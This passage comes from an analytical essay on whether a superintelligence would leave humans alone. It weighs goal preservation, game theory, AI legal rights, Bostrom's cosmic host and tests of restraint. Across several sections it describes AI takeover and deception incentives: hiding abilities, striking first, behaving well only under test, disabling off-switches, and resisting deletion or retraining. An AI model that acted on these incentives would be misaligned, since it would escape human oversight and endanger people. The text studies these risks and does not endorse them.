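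Their underlying disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. Suppose Marian, without the button, will spend the second day wanting only to sit in the sun, which she can easily do. A day's goal has a value of 1 if she meets it and 0 if she doesn't.

| How Marian judges the second day | She presses the button | She doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has now | 1 | 0 |
| By the goal she will have then | 1 | 1 |

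Marian should press the button if she judges the future by her present goal, but she has no reason to if she judges each day by the goal she will have on that day. When it comes to their deepest concerns, most people judge the future by what they care about now. Gandhi, for example, would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, even if he were told he would be content afterwards.

One participant in the discussion wrote the difference as a formula. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the state of the world on each day, and let *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on be the agent's values on that day. An agent that protects its goals tries to maximise

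*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₁(*s*₂) + *V*₁(*s*₃) + …,

which applies today's values to every day. The alternative is to maximise

*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + ….

An agent of the second type would want to give itself very easy goals, such as wanting every wall to be the colour it already is. It would be useless for painting walls, so a company that wants its AI to finish long jobs has a reason to build something closer to the first type.

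Southan replied that the paper doesn't assume either formula and doesn't predict what agents will do. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational. He also found it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons. He claims only that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't break any rule of instrumental rationality.

If he is right, the timing problem removes one obstacle for the optimist, since a superintelligence could stop wanting to dominate people without making any mistake. But it doesn't give the superintelligence a reason to stop, and it applies equally to good goals. An AI that cared about people could stop caring overnight, and this would be no more irrational than Marian losing interest in her wall.

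### Whether cleverer people are kinder

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in *Beyond AI* (2007) that smarter creatures tend to be kinder. Supporters of this view cite game theory, comparisons between animals and between people, and humanity's moral progress. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel likewise expects intelligence and final goals to be closely connected in practice, even if almost any combination is possible in principle.

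The evidence from game theory is mostly about cooperation that benefits both sides. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, the high scorers cooperated more, but they were no more likely than the low scorers to say they did so because it was right. Moral progress is stronger evidence, because people abolished slavery in law almost everywhere. They did so because they had better arguments and, in many places, because slaves revolted and campaigners persisted, not because they had become more intelligent than Aristotle, who had defended slavery. A superintelligence might follow the arguments more easily than any slave-owner did, but it would have much less to fear from a revolt.

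Many individuals are exceptions. Armstrong observes that famous scientists have ranged from the humanitarian, such as Darwin, to the vindictive, such as Newton. A few did much worse. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Philipp Lenard became a devoted Nazi, the mathematician Ted Kaczynski posted bombs to strangers, and the microbiologist Shirō Ishii ran lethal experiments on prisoners for the Japanese army.

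The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is not persuaded by such lists. He says most of the professors who became Nazis were second-rate and resented their better colleagues, and he counts Werner Heisenberg among the few exceptions. He may be right that brilliance and cruelty go together less often than chance would predict, but neither he nor Armstrong offers a proper sample, and even a reliable pattern among people might not hold for machines. Nearly all humans, clever or not, are born with some capacity for sympathy, which intelligence may help them apply more widely, but a machine without that capacity would have no sympathy to apply.

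Aaronson's better argument concerns the usual story of the paperclip maximiser, in which the machine masters human moral philosophy to deceive people more effectively but never uses it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

Most formal defences of the orthogonality thesis show only that an agent could be highly intelligent without being benevolent. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman's paper *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010) uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and maximises whatever reward it is given. As Müller and Cannon explain, greater intelligence in this model means earning more reward in a wider range of surroundings, and the agent has no way to revise the reward. This refutes the claim that intelligence must *always* bring benevolence. But the model assumes a fixed goal,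 so we can't use it to determine whether real systems will have one. AIXI is also impossible to build, since no computer could carry out its calculations.

Armstrong tries to bring the argument closer to real machines by asking what someone who denies the thesis must believe. That person must think there is some goal that nobody could ever build an efficient agent to pursue. Human engineers would have to fail even with a million years, enormous resources, and a powerful being threatening to destroy them all unless they succeeded. This is very hard to believe about making paperclips, or about ruling the world, which some highly capable people have wanted to do. Aaronson doesn't have to believe it, because he can say that a dangerous superintelligence is possible but that ordinary methods of building AI are unlikely to produce one. Armstrong himself says that for AI designers the thesis is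 mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

Many people who haven't heard that warning make the assumption it cautions against. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants to find out whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In one study, 362 British people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In both versions, a scientific breakthrough raised the character's intelligence from very low to superhuman. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. Participants rated moral competence, such as understanding why people call something wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm.

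After the breakthrough, ratings of moral competence rose by about two and a half points on a seven-point scale for both Tom and the AI, which is reasonable because a more intelligent agent should understand moral norms better. But ratings of moral motivation also rose, by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for the AI. People therefore expected the AI to care more about others, although they had learned only that it was better at getting what it wanted.

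In another study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly what such a breakthrough would change. On average, they expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. People can evidently believe that a superior mind would be kind and also fear that it would be a threat, so the popularity of either view is poor evidence that it is true. Participants may also have been generalising from AI products they had used, where the more intelligent models often do behave better. Myers and Everett reply that people who reason this way are right for the wrong reason, because safety training made those models behave well, and that such people would keep trusting a more intelligent model even after its makers had cut back on that training.

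## When cooperation pays a stronger agent

Ethiopian wolves leave young geladas alone because hunting rodents beside the herd gets them more food. A superintelligence that never came to care about people might leave them alone for a similar reason. That would depend on how much it gained from dealing with them and how well it could manage without them.

### Repeated dealings

Suppose a bakery buys flour from a mill every month. The mill can send good flour or stale flour, and the bakery can pay the bill or make up a reason not to. If both are honest, each gains 3 that month, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in any single month each side gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. But the bakery will need flour next month too, and the mill can respond to one unpaid bill by sending stale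 flour from then on.

Let δ be the weight the bakery gives to next month compared with this month, a number between 0 and 1. An impatient bakery has a low δ, and so does one that may soon go out of business. If both sides stay honest forever, the bakery's total is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it cheats now, it gains 5 once and then *P* every month, where *P* is what it gets after the relationship has broken down. Its total is then

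5 + *P*δ + *P*δ² + … = 5 + *P*δ/(1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

δ ≥ 2/(5 − *P*).

With *P* at 1, the bakery will stay honest only if next month counts for at least half as much to it as this month. If it bought a small mill and could still make 2.5 a month after cooperation broke down, that threshold would rise to 0.8. If it could make 3 or more, even a very patient bakery would not stay honest, because a breakdown would leave it no worse off than an ordinary honest month.

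Greater intelligence can move the threshold in either direction. It probably helps an agent manage alone, which raises *P* and therefore the threshold. But it may also help the agent gain more from cooperating, which lowers the threshold. If the bakery could make 4 from an honest month instead of 3, with its own mill still worth 2.5, the threshold would drop to 0.4.

Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an agent that expects its partner to cheat does better by cheating too. In the prisoner's dilemma that Proto and colleagues gave to students, the threshold is only 0.08 by the same reasoning, yet the students cooperated little when the chance of another round was 0.5.

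The mill's threat also works only if the mill will still be there next month. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Repetition can't keep the peace between them, however long they expect to share a town, because whoever is killed can't retaliate. An agent strong enough to eliminate its partner or permanently disarm it is in the gunslingers' position rather than the bakery's.

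### Bargaining instead of fighting

Fearon's main question is why rational countries ever go to war, given how wasteful war is. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight over it instead, each loses $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because a fight would waste $40 in total.

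A much stronger side has less reason to be generous. If it has a 99 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, but would lose 5 in the fight whatever the outcome, it expects 99 − 5 = 94 from fighting and will concede at most 6.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its cost of fighting | Most that the weaker side can get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 70 |
| 99% | 5 | 6 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The weaker side may well get less than this, because its prospects in a fight are so poor that it would accept almost anything.

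Peace can therefore last even when its terms are close to submission. A small country that hands over its mines, ports and foreign policy to avoid an invasion is at peace, but on Pettit's account its powerful neighbour still dominates it. A superintelligence may likewise prefer a deal to a war, and the deal could still leave people with almost nothing.

Fearon measures the losses from fighting relative to the value of what the two sides are fighting over, so the scale of an AI's plans matters. An agent that wanted all the matter in the solar system might consider a war that destroyed ten cities a trivial loss, even if the same war might be a heavy loss to an agent that wanted to run a few factories.

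His argument that a deal is always available requires three conditions. The two sides must not enjoy gambling, they must be able to divide what they are fighting over, and they must recognise that there is only one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. When these conditions hold, he thinks rational opponents go to war for essentially two reasons.

One reason is that neither side can trust what the other says about its strength. If each of the two people with $100 at stake is sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy both. They could compare their strengths first, but each would gain by exaggerating. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians supposed. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining how they planned to win would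 have spoiled the plan. An AI might hide its abilities for the same reasons, and people might hide a means of shutting it down. Greater intelligence would help an AI estimate its chances, but it wouldn't make people more likely to believe the estimate.

### Promises after power has shifted

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would like the same deal but one would later have a reason to break it. A rapid change in relative strength can cause this, so it is the more serious problem for people building ever more capable AI.

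Suppose people and an AI have resources worth 100 to divide this decade, and another 100 next decade. If they fight now, the winner keeps everything in both decades. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning now, and fighting costs each side 10, so a war is worth

0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130

to people and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the AI. Any deal that gave people between 130 and 150 of the 200 would suit both sides. By next decade, however, the AI will have a 99 per cent chance of winning at a cost of 5, and will then concede at most 6. Even if it gives people all 100 this decade, they can expect no more than 106 in total. They do better to attack now.

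The AI would promise people another 30 next decade, but once it was that strong, nothing would make it keep the promise. Fearon stresses that a declining power in this position fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. An AI that understood this would have a reason to conceal its growing strength, or to strike first, much as Hobbes's distrustful neighbours do.

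A large advantage from attacking first can also prevent a deal. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins nine times in ten. A surprise attack is then worth $90 − $20 = $70 to either person, and no split of $100 gives both of them $70. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself, and points out that the European powers of 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle. Software that could disable an opponent's computers within minutes might make the advantage larger than it was in 1914.

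Fearon also considers whether wars happen because some things, such as a throne, can't be shared. He finds this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually compensate each other or draw lots, as some Mafia families apparently do for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too, since drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result. Similarly, people and an AI could agree on when the AI may be switched off, even if the power to do so looks indivisible. It would be harder to make both sides keep to the agreement.

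Countries can sometimes solve a commitment problem by having a stronger third party enforce the deal, but there might be no party on Earth stronger than a superintelligence. The alternative is to build an AI that values keeping its word and let others check that it does. That would require solving the problem of choosing an AI's goals, which the argument from self-interest was supposed to make unnecessary.

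### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

In the bargaining model, the weaker side gets more than its slim chance of victory would justify only because the stronger side would suffer losses in fighting it. Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asks what people would owe to a weaker side that could inflict no losses. He imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so inferior in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us suffer for angering them. He thinks that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, because "whatever we covet, they must instantly resign," and only our compassion would protect them.

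Hume reaches this conclusion because he thinks rules of justice, mainly rules about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother to own things. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever it belonged to. People who loved their neighbours as much as themselves would not need fences or contracts. Rules between very unequal creatures are useless to the stronger ones, who lose nothing by breaking them, just as the bakery whose own mill is as good as its supplier's loses nothing by dropping the supplier.

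Hume's claim about extreme plenty gives some reason for hope. If an AI could make almost anything from very little, and its wants were limited, it would have less to gain from taking people's possessions.

Hume's real-world examples are animals, colonised peoples and women. He says that people do stand in this relation to animals, and that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans were wrong, and a stronger side has an obvious motive for that mistake. Hume says that men acting together are strong enough to keep women in slavery, and in many nations do, but that women can usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. His explanation is patronising, but it usefully suggests that a group that can't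 defeat its rulers may still win rights if it can divide them. People facing several powerful AI systems with different goals might find allies among them, which they couldn't do if there were only one system or if all the systems had the same goals.

Hume's view of what we owe the weak faces a strong objection. A paralysed woman can't resist a nurse who steals her savings, but the theft is plainly unjust, not merely unkind. If so, duties of justice don't depend on the victim's power to retaliate. Hume's account is more convincing as an explanation of why powerful agents who care only about their own interests obey rules. That explanation matters more than the duty for predicting what a superintelligence would do. It implies that only kindness would protect people, so they would have no protection from an indifferent superintelligence.

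### Gauthier's self-interested morality

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest gives people a reason to keep agreements even when they could gain by breaking them. He contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most on each occasion, so she breaks an agreement whenever she would gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with anyone she expects to do the same. Gauthier argues that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser, because other people will offer her deals that they won't offer a straightforward one.

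The argument requires people to be able to judge one another's characters fairly well. Take the bakery's payoffs again, but with a new partner every time, so that nobody can punish a cheat later. Every partner is a constrained maximiser, who will be honest only with someone who seems honest. If partners recognise an honest person 90 per cent of the time, she can expect

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

A cheat who passes for honest 30 per cent of the time can expect

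0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2,

so honesty pays. If the cheat becomes a better actor and passes for honest 60 per cent of the time, she can expect 3.4, and it no longer does.

A superintelligence might be very good at pretending to be trustworthy. But engineers can record everything an AI writes, examine its internal workings and test thousands of copies of it, which nobody can do with a business partner. If these methods became reliable enough, an AI might have more to gain from being trustworthy than any human has. Until then, Gauthier's argument gives a clever agent a reason to *seem* trustworthy, which is less than people need from it.

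Gauthier faces Hume's difficulty too. He bases morality on agreements that benefit everyone who takes part, so those with nothing to offer fall outside it. He accepted this, though many critics consider it a decisive objection. He does help some weaker parties by requiring that nobody enter the bargaining with an advantage gained by making the others worse off, so a robber, for example, can't count ending his attack as a concession.

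He illustrates the reason for this condition with a fable about slave-owners who realise that whips and guards are expensive. They free their slaves, believing that both sides will be better off if the slaves serve willingly. Once free, the slaves see no reason to go on serving. When terms are forced on people, they tend to keep them only while the force lasts. Human masters therefore have a selfish reason to offer fair terms, because their power may fade. A superintelligence that expected to stay in charge forever would have no such reason.

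### Comparative advantage

Even a party that is worse at everything may have something to offer. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein hope this will give AI a lasting reason to cooperate. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because the half hour she saves is worth $500. Betty is slower at tax returns but gives up less to do them, which is what economists mean by a comparative advantage.

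The same reasoning can apply to an AI. Suppose that in one day an AI can do 100 units of research or repair 20 servers, and a technician called Ruth can do 1 unit of research or repair 4 servers. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 5 units of research for each server it repairs, while Ruth gives up only a quarter of a unit. If the AI pays her the equivalent of 1 unit per server, she earns 4 units a day instead of the 1 she could produce by doing research. Her four repairs free the AI to do another 20 units of research, so it gains 16 units after paying her.

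But Ruth also uses land and energy. Suppose the land that grows her food and the electricity that heats her home could instead support enough computers to do a tenth of the AI's daily work. The AI then has to compare what it saves by hiring her with what it could gain by taking the land and electricity.

| | Research the AI gives up per repair | Saved by hiring Ruth, before wages | Gained by taking her land and energy | Better for the AI |
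|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 20 | 10 | Hire her |
| Ten times better at research only | 50 | 200 | 100 | Hire her |
| Ten times better at repairs only | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | Take them |
| Ten times better at both | 5 | 20 | 100 | Take them |

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can become more valuable as an AI grows more capable, and they are right about an AI that improves mainly at the work it cares about most. But an AI that improves equally at everything saves no more by hiring Ruth than it did before, while her land becomes ten times as useful to it. The theory of comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it shows that two parties can both gain by trading what they have but assumes that neither will take what the other has.

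The table leaves out what the AI would lose by taking the land. If Ruth and her neighbours could make it lose the equivalent of 90 units a day, its net gain from the seizure would be only 10, and hiring her would again be better. Whether trade protects people therefore depends partly on how well they can defend themselves.

Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They say the outcome depends on which resource the AI is short of. People don't need advanced computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could hire people for some of its work, keep its chips for better uses, and pay the people in something it has plenty of. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips instead. It might, but an AI with open-ended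 goals would also want to build more chips, and the factories would take up land and energy too.

Ruth also might not be able to live on her wages. Trade can benefit both sides even at a wage of almost nothing, and an AI that bought up farmland could make food more expensive. Ruth would be much safer if she owned her land and a court would defend her title to it.

### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on courts. In their view, present law pushes people and AI towards conflict. An AI is the property of the company that made it, so the company may delete or retrain it as soon as a more obedient model is available. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to resist, and the police and the army would take the company's side. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

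| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for people |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for people | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. If neither attacked, they would get 3,000 each. "Attacking" here includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

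Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. People would then make the AI work for them without destroying it. To keep the peace, they would have to leave the AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and still keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. This is possible if a one-sided victory is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth only 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since whatever the AI received would come out of their own share.

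Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs some of the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court would make the buyer provide it. A contract never to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But the two sides could make many small deals. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. Unlike the gunslingers, each side would then gain more from keeping the peace than from attacking.

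The figure of 1,667 deals leaves out any discounting of the future. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general just mean that more deals were needed, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of deals is enough. If each deal counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, an endless series is worth only 3,000. Frequent trading makes the threshold easier to meet. With one deal a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing next year about 80 per cent as much as this year, which a patient AI could easily do. But an AI that faced a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of being replaced by a newer model would value the whole series at 3,000 at most, unless its new rights protected it.

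In the model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 however long the two sides have been trading. But a real AI could trade peacefully for twenty years, keep its earnings, and then seize a world that trade had made much richer. For peace to last, future trade has to be worth more than an attack at every point, not just at the start. This is hardest to achieve if the AI is growing stronger in the meantime.

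Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side has to trust the other to see it that way. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their solution turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where it is best to cooperate with a cooperator and to attack an attacker. How much suspicion peace can survive depends on the value of trade. Suppose one side thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will attack, and future trade is worth *V*. It will prefer to trade if

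(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 5,000.

A suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to start a war when *V* is 5,001, but peace can survive a suspicion of up to about 94 per cent when *V* is 20,000. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AIs are still easy to control, because people would then be giving something up, which would show that they meant it. Fearon thinks two countries in a stag hunt could easily solve the problem by talking, but this is less reassuring when one side may be a much better liar than the other.

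As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, which now have less religious conflict than other cities. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries also suggest that it promotes peace. But these are mostly cases in which neither side could easily take over the other's economy and run it alone. When one side can, trade may lead to conquest. The English East India Company went to India to buy spices and cloth, and ended up ruling much of the country.

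The most serious objection is that rights would help AIs become too powerful to need people. An AI that can own property can buy computers, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to disclose how they used their computing power, and could not improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would have no right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. People could also prepare an off switch that worked some of the time, or a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI seized power.

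These measures would give people something to bargain with. In Fearon's terms, they might raise the stronger side's cost of fighting from 0.1 back to 5. However, an AI planning to take over would try to disable them first, and it would obey a court's penalties only while somebody could enforce them. Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of defeating people but also a good deal to lose. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it had nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from them. If the first AI considered for rights is already that powerful, they write, people will die whether or not they grant it rights.

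### The cosmic host

A superintelligence that had nothing to fear from people might still worry about more powerful beings. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that it would probably not be the most powerful being in existence. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the being or group of beings with the most influence over reality as a whole. The host might consist of ancient alien civilisations, superintelligences they built, or a god. If we live in a computer simulation, the host might include whoever is running it.

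Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because many different theories imply one. For example, if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Most of them would be too far away ever to reach us. But a superintelligence might eventually meet some of them, and even those it never met might be able to predict how it would behave. They could then use that prediction to decide how to treat things in their own region that it cared about.

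Powerful beings that deal with one another in these ways might develop common norms, as countries have. A superintelligence would be better than people at working out what the norms were, and it would have a selfish reason to follow them if breaking them had consequences. Bostrom adds that there may also be moral reasons, but that these would influence only a superintelligence with moral motives. He expects a good "cosmic citizen" to be modest, lawful and cooperative. The norms might include decent treatment of weaker beings. If so, a superintelligence that was weak compared with the host would be in the position of Hume's helpless creatures, and it might spare people because it had an interest in a rule that protected the weak.

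Nobody knows whether the norms include any such rule. Bostrom warns people against insisting that their own norms must prevail. He mentions several ways the host might weigh interests, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per unit of available energy. People would do badly under the second. He also thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, and might in some circumstances prefer one that doesn't share human values.

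The online essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host is mostly unfalsifiable. It objects that he relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. The last assumption matters most for people's safety. A superintelligence with no evidence about the host can only guess at its wishes, and different guesses can cancel out.

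Suppose that taking over the Earth would be worth 5 more to an AI than sharing it, and that the AI thinks there is a 6 per cent chance that a host would punish a takeover with a loss of 100. The expected punishment is 6, which is more than the 5 it would gain, so the AI leaves people alone. But suppose it also sees a 4 per cent chance that a host would punish it just as severely for leaving such a valuable planet in human hands. Sharing then has an expected punishment of 4. Taking over adds only 2 to that, which is less than the 5 it would gain, so the AI takes over.

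## Restraint in an agent that could dominate

An agent shows restraint when it could dominate others with acceptable effort, risk and retaliation, but doesn't. An AI that spares people only because a cosmic host might punish it is not showing restraint, because it would have no reason to spare them once it stopped believing in the host. An agent's own reluctance doesn't make it unable to dominate in this sense. If it did, a very reluctant agent would count as unable to dominate, and nobody could ever show restraint.

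Suppose the owners of four bakeries are in hospital for six weeks. Each has a bookkeeper, and none of the bookkeepers takes anything. Nora doesn't know how to move the money. Priya knows how but expects an auditor to catch her. Carol is waiting until spring, when the owner will sign the lease over to her and she can take the whole business. Ines could take over tomorrow and get away with it, but she leaves the bakery alone. Only Ines is showing restraint, but the accounts look the same at all four bakeries.

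A change of circumstances might expose Nora, who might steal once somebody taught her the accounts, or Priya, who might steal once the auditor retired. Carol is harder to catch, because she behaves well whenever she suspects a test or expects a better chance later. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be like Carol or like Ines, and that the Carol type mistakes a test for a real opportunity one time in 100. After the AI passes 100 tests, the probability that it is like Ines rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If a cleverer Carol makes that mistake only one time in 10,000, the probability after 100 passed tests is barely above 50 per cent. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of restraint in a more intelligent agent.

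Punishing an AI's failures of restraint can make things worse. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario where developers catch an AI misbehaving, train it not to, and carry on. Each round leaves an AI that is more patient or harder to detect, until the developers see no misbehaviour. Yudkowsky points out that people can be hard to read for a simpler reason: nobody has ever offered your unambitious friend the universe, so his quiet life is poor evidence of what he would do with it.

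Mathematical models can also blur the difference. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an AI's incentive to confront people depends on how much it values the future, how likely they are to shut it down, and what it would lose in a conflict. Impatient agents don't confront anyone even when shutdown is quite likely, so peace can also result from impatience rather than restraint. The model can represent an agent that doesn't want a conflict by assigning it an enormous loss from one, but an agent that fears a crushing defeat would then look the same, even though only the fear would fade as the agent grew stronger.

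A better test is to ask the agent to give up something that only a patient schemer would mind losing. Requiring a second signature on the lease would ruin Carol's plan but take away nothing Ines wanted. George Washington gave this kind of evidence in 1783, when he resigned command of a victorious army and went home to his farm. The test isn't perfect, since an AI might accept a check it knew how to evade, or refuse one because it distrusted the people who would operate it.

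### Goals that are soon satisfied

An agent that could dominate may not try to if its goal is modest. If it only wants to make ten paperclips, a small workshop is enough, and ruling the world would add almost nothing. However, it could always use more resources to check its work, as in Bostrom's example of an agent that makes 32 paperclips.

Say that success is worth 1 to the agent. A recount that raises its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth

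0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009,

and another that raises it to 99.999 per cent is worth 0.00009. If recounts cost nothing, the agent never stops. If each costs 0.0005 in effort, it does the first and skips the second. The cost has to keep up with the agent's abilities, though. If better technology cut it to 0.00005, the second recount would be worthwhile as well.

Taking over the world to get a better recount would also put the agent's paperclips at risk. If it saw even a one-in-a-thousand chance of people fighting back and destroying them, it would expect to lose 0.001 by trying, more than the 0.0009 it stood to gain. This is a good reason not to expect war over a recount while people can still fight, but the agent would again be deterred by the risk of defeat rather than showing restraint. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, lists other reasons an agent might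 not take over, including short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. For example, an agent that cares only about how many paperclips there are at noon today would gain nothing from a recount tomorrow.

All these agents still choose the best available plan. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually don't. They *satisfice*, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. A satisficer could notice that a recount was worth 0.0009 and still skip it, even if it had no downside.

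According to *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, such an agent might not stay that way. An easy way for it to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximiser, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. One commenter on the essay gave the example of Sally, who wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips and goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects

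0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for ten and can expect exactly 9. So she makes the change.

Sally has this reason to become a maximiser only because she can't reach her target otherwise. If her target were 8.5, she could remain a satisficer. But a satisficer that doesn't need to become a maximiser may still become one, or build one, since it accepts any plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky remarks that if a very lazy person could create hard-working genies to serve him, that might be the laziest thing to do.

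The obvious fix is to specify how the agent should choose among acceptable plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planning method that does this. The user specifies a range of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The agent works out which results would still be possible after each action and picks actions that keep its expected total within the range. Because it doesn't try to maximize anything, it usually has several suitable actions and can choose cautious ones. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any achievable target if its model of its surroundings is correct and complete.

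The preference for caution is essential, because ten stolen apples cost nothing and so meet the fruit target. Dima and colleagues also mention quantilizers, agents that rank the actions in some ordinary range of behaviour and choose at random from the best few per cent. If one in a million of the things a person might do would be a disaster, choosing at random from the best tenth raises the risk to at most one in 100,000. That is much safer than picking the top-ranked action, which could be the disaster, though the risk adds up over many decisions.

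Diminishing returns can also discourage an agent from gambling. Suppose an AI can have 70 units of resources by cooperating, or try for 100 with an 80 per cent chance of success and nothing if it fails. If each unit is worth as much as the last, the attempt is worth 80, so the AI makes it. If the value of resources grows only with their square root, the attempt is worth 0.8 × √100 = 8 and cooperation is worth √70, or about 8.4, so the AI cooperates unless its chance of success exceeds about 84 per cent. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports an attempt to train this attitude into AI systems so that people could make deals with them. As a side effect, the training strengthened the systems' preference for immediate reward, and the paper advises against relying on the method until researchers understand why.

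Redwood Research proposes to give AI systems what they want when it is easy to provide. An AI that wants a high score, for example, could be given one as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers. If that gave it 99 per cent of what it could ever get, and it was 90 per cent sure that the developers would keep the deal, cooperation would be worth 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89, and it would prefer a takeover only if its chance of success was above 89 per cent. This could be very useful with an AI of middling power, but Redwood Research accepts that a vastly more powerful one might well be that confident of success. The AI might also have a more ambitious wish, and satisfying its small wants could leave it free to concentrate on that one.

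### Rules that no gain can outweigh

The coffee robot's penalty for harming people fails once the delivery is important enough. An agent that follows a rule instead first discards every plan that involves a forbidden act, then chooses the best of the rest, so raising the stakes makes no difference. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rules "side constraints". Many people live by some of them. For example, a surgeon with five dying patients does not weigh their lives against the life of a healthy visitor whose organs could save them all.

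A rule that would restrain such an agent is hard to state. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that has a safety goal alongside its main one. If the safety goal were perfect, there would be little to fear, but the two goals will probably conflict, and the AI can then serve its main goal by finding loopholes in the safety goal. When the most valuable plans are forbidden, the best permitted plan will often be the one that most resembles them. For example, an AI that is forbidden to seize control by lying might buy up companies instead.

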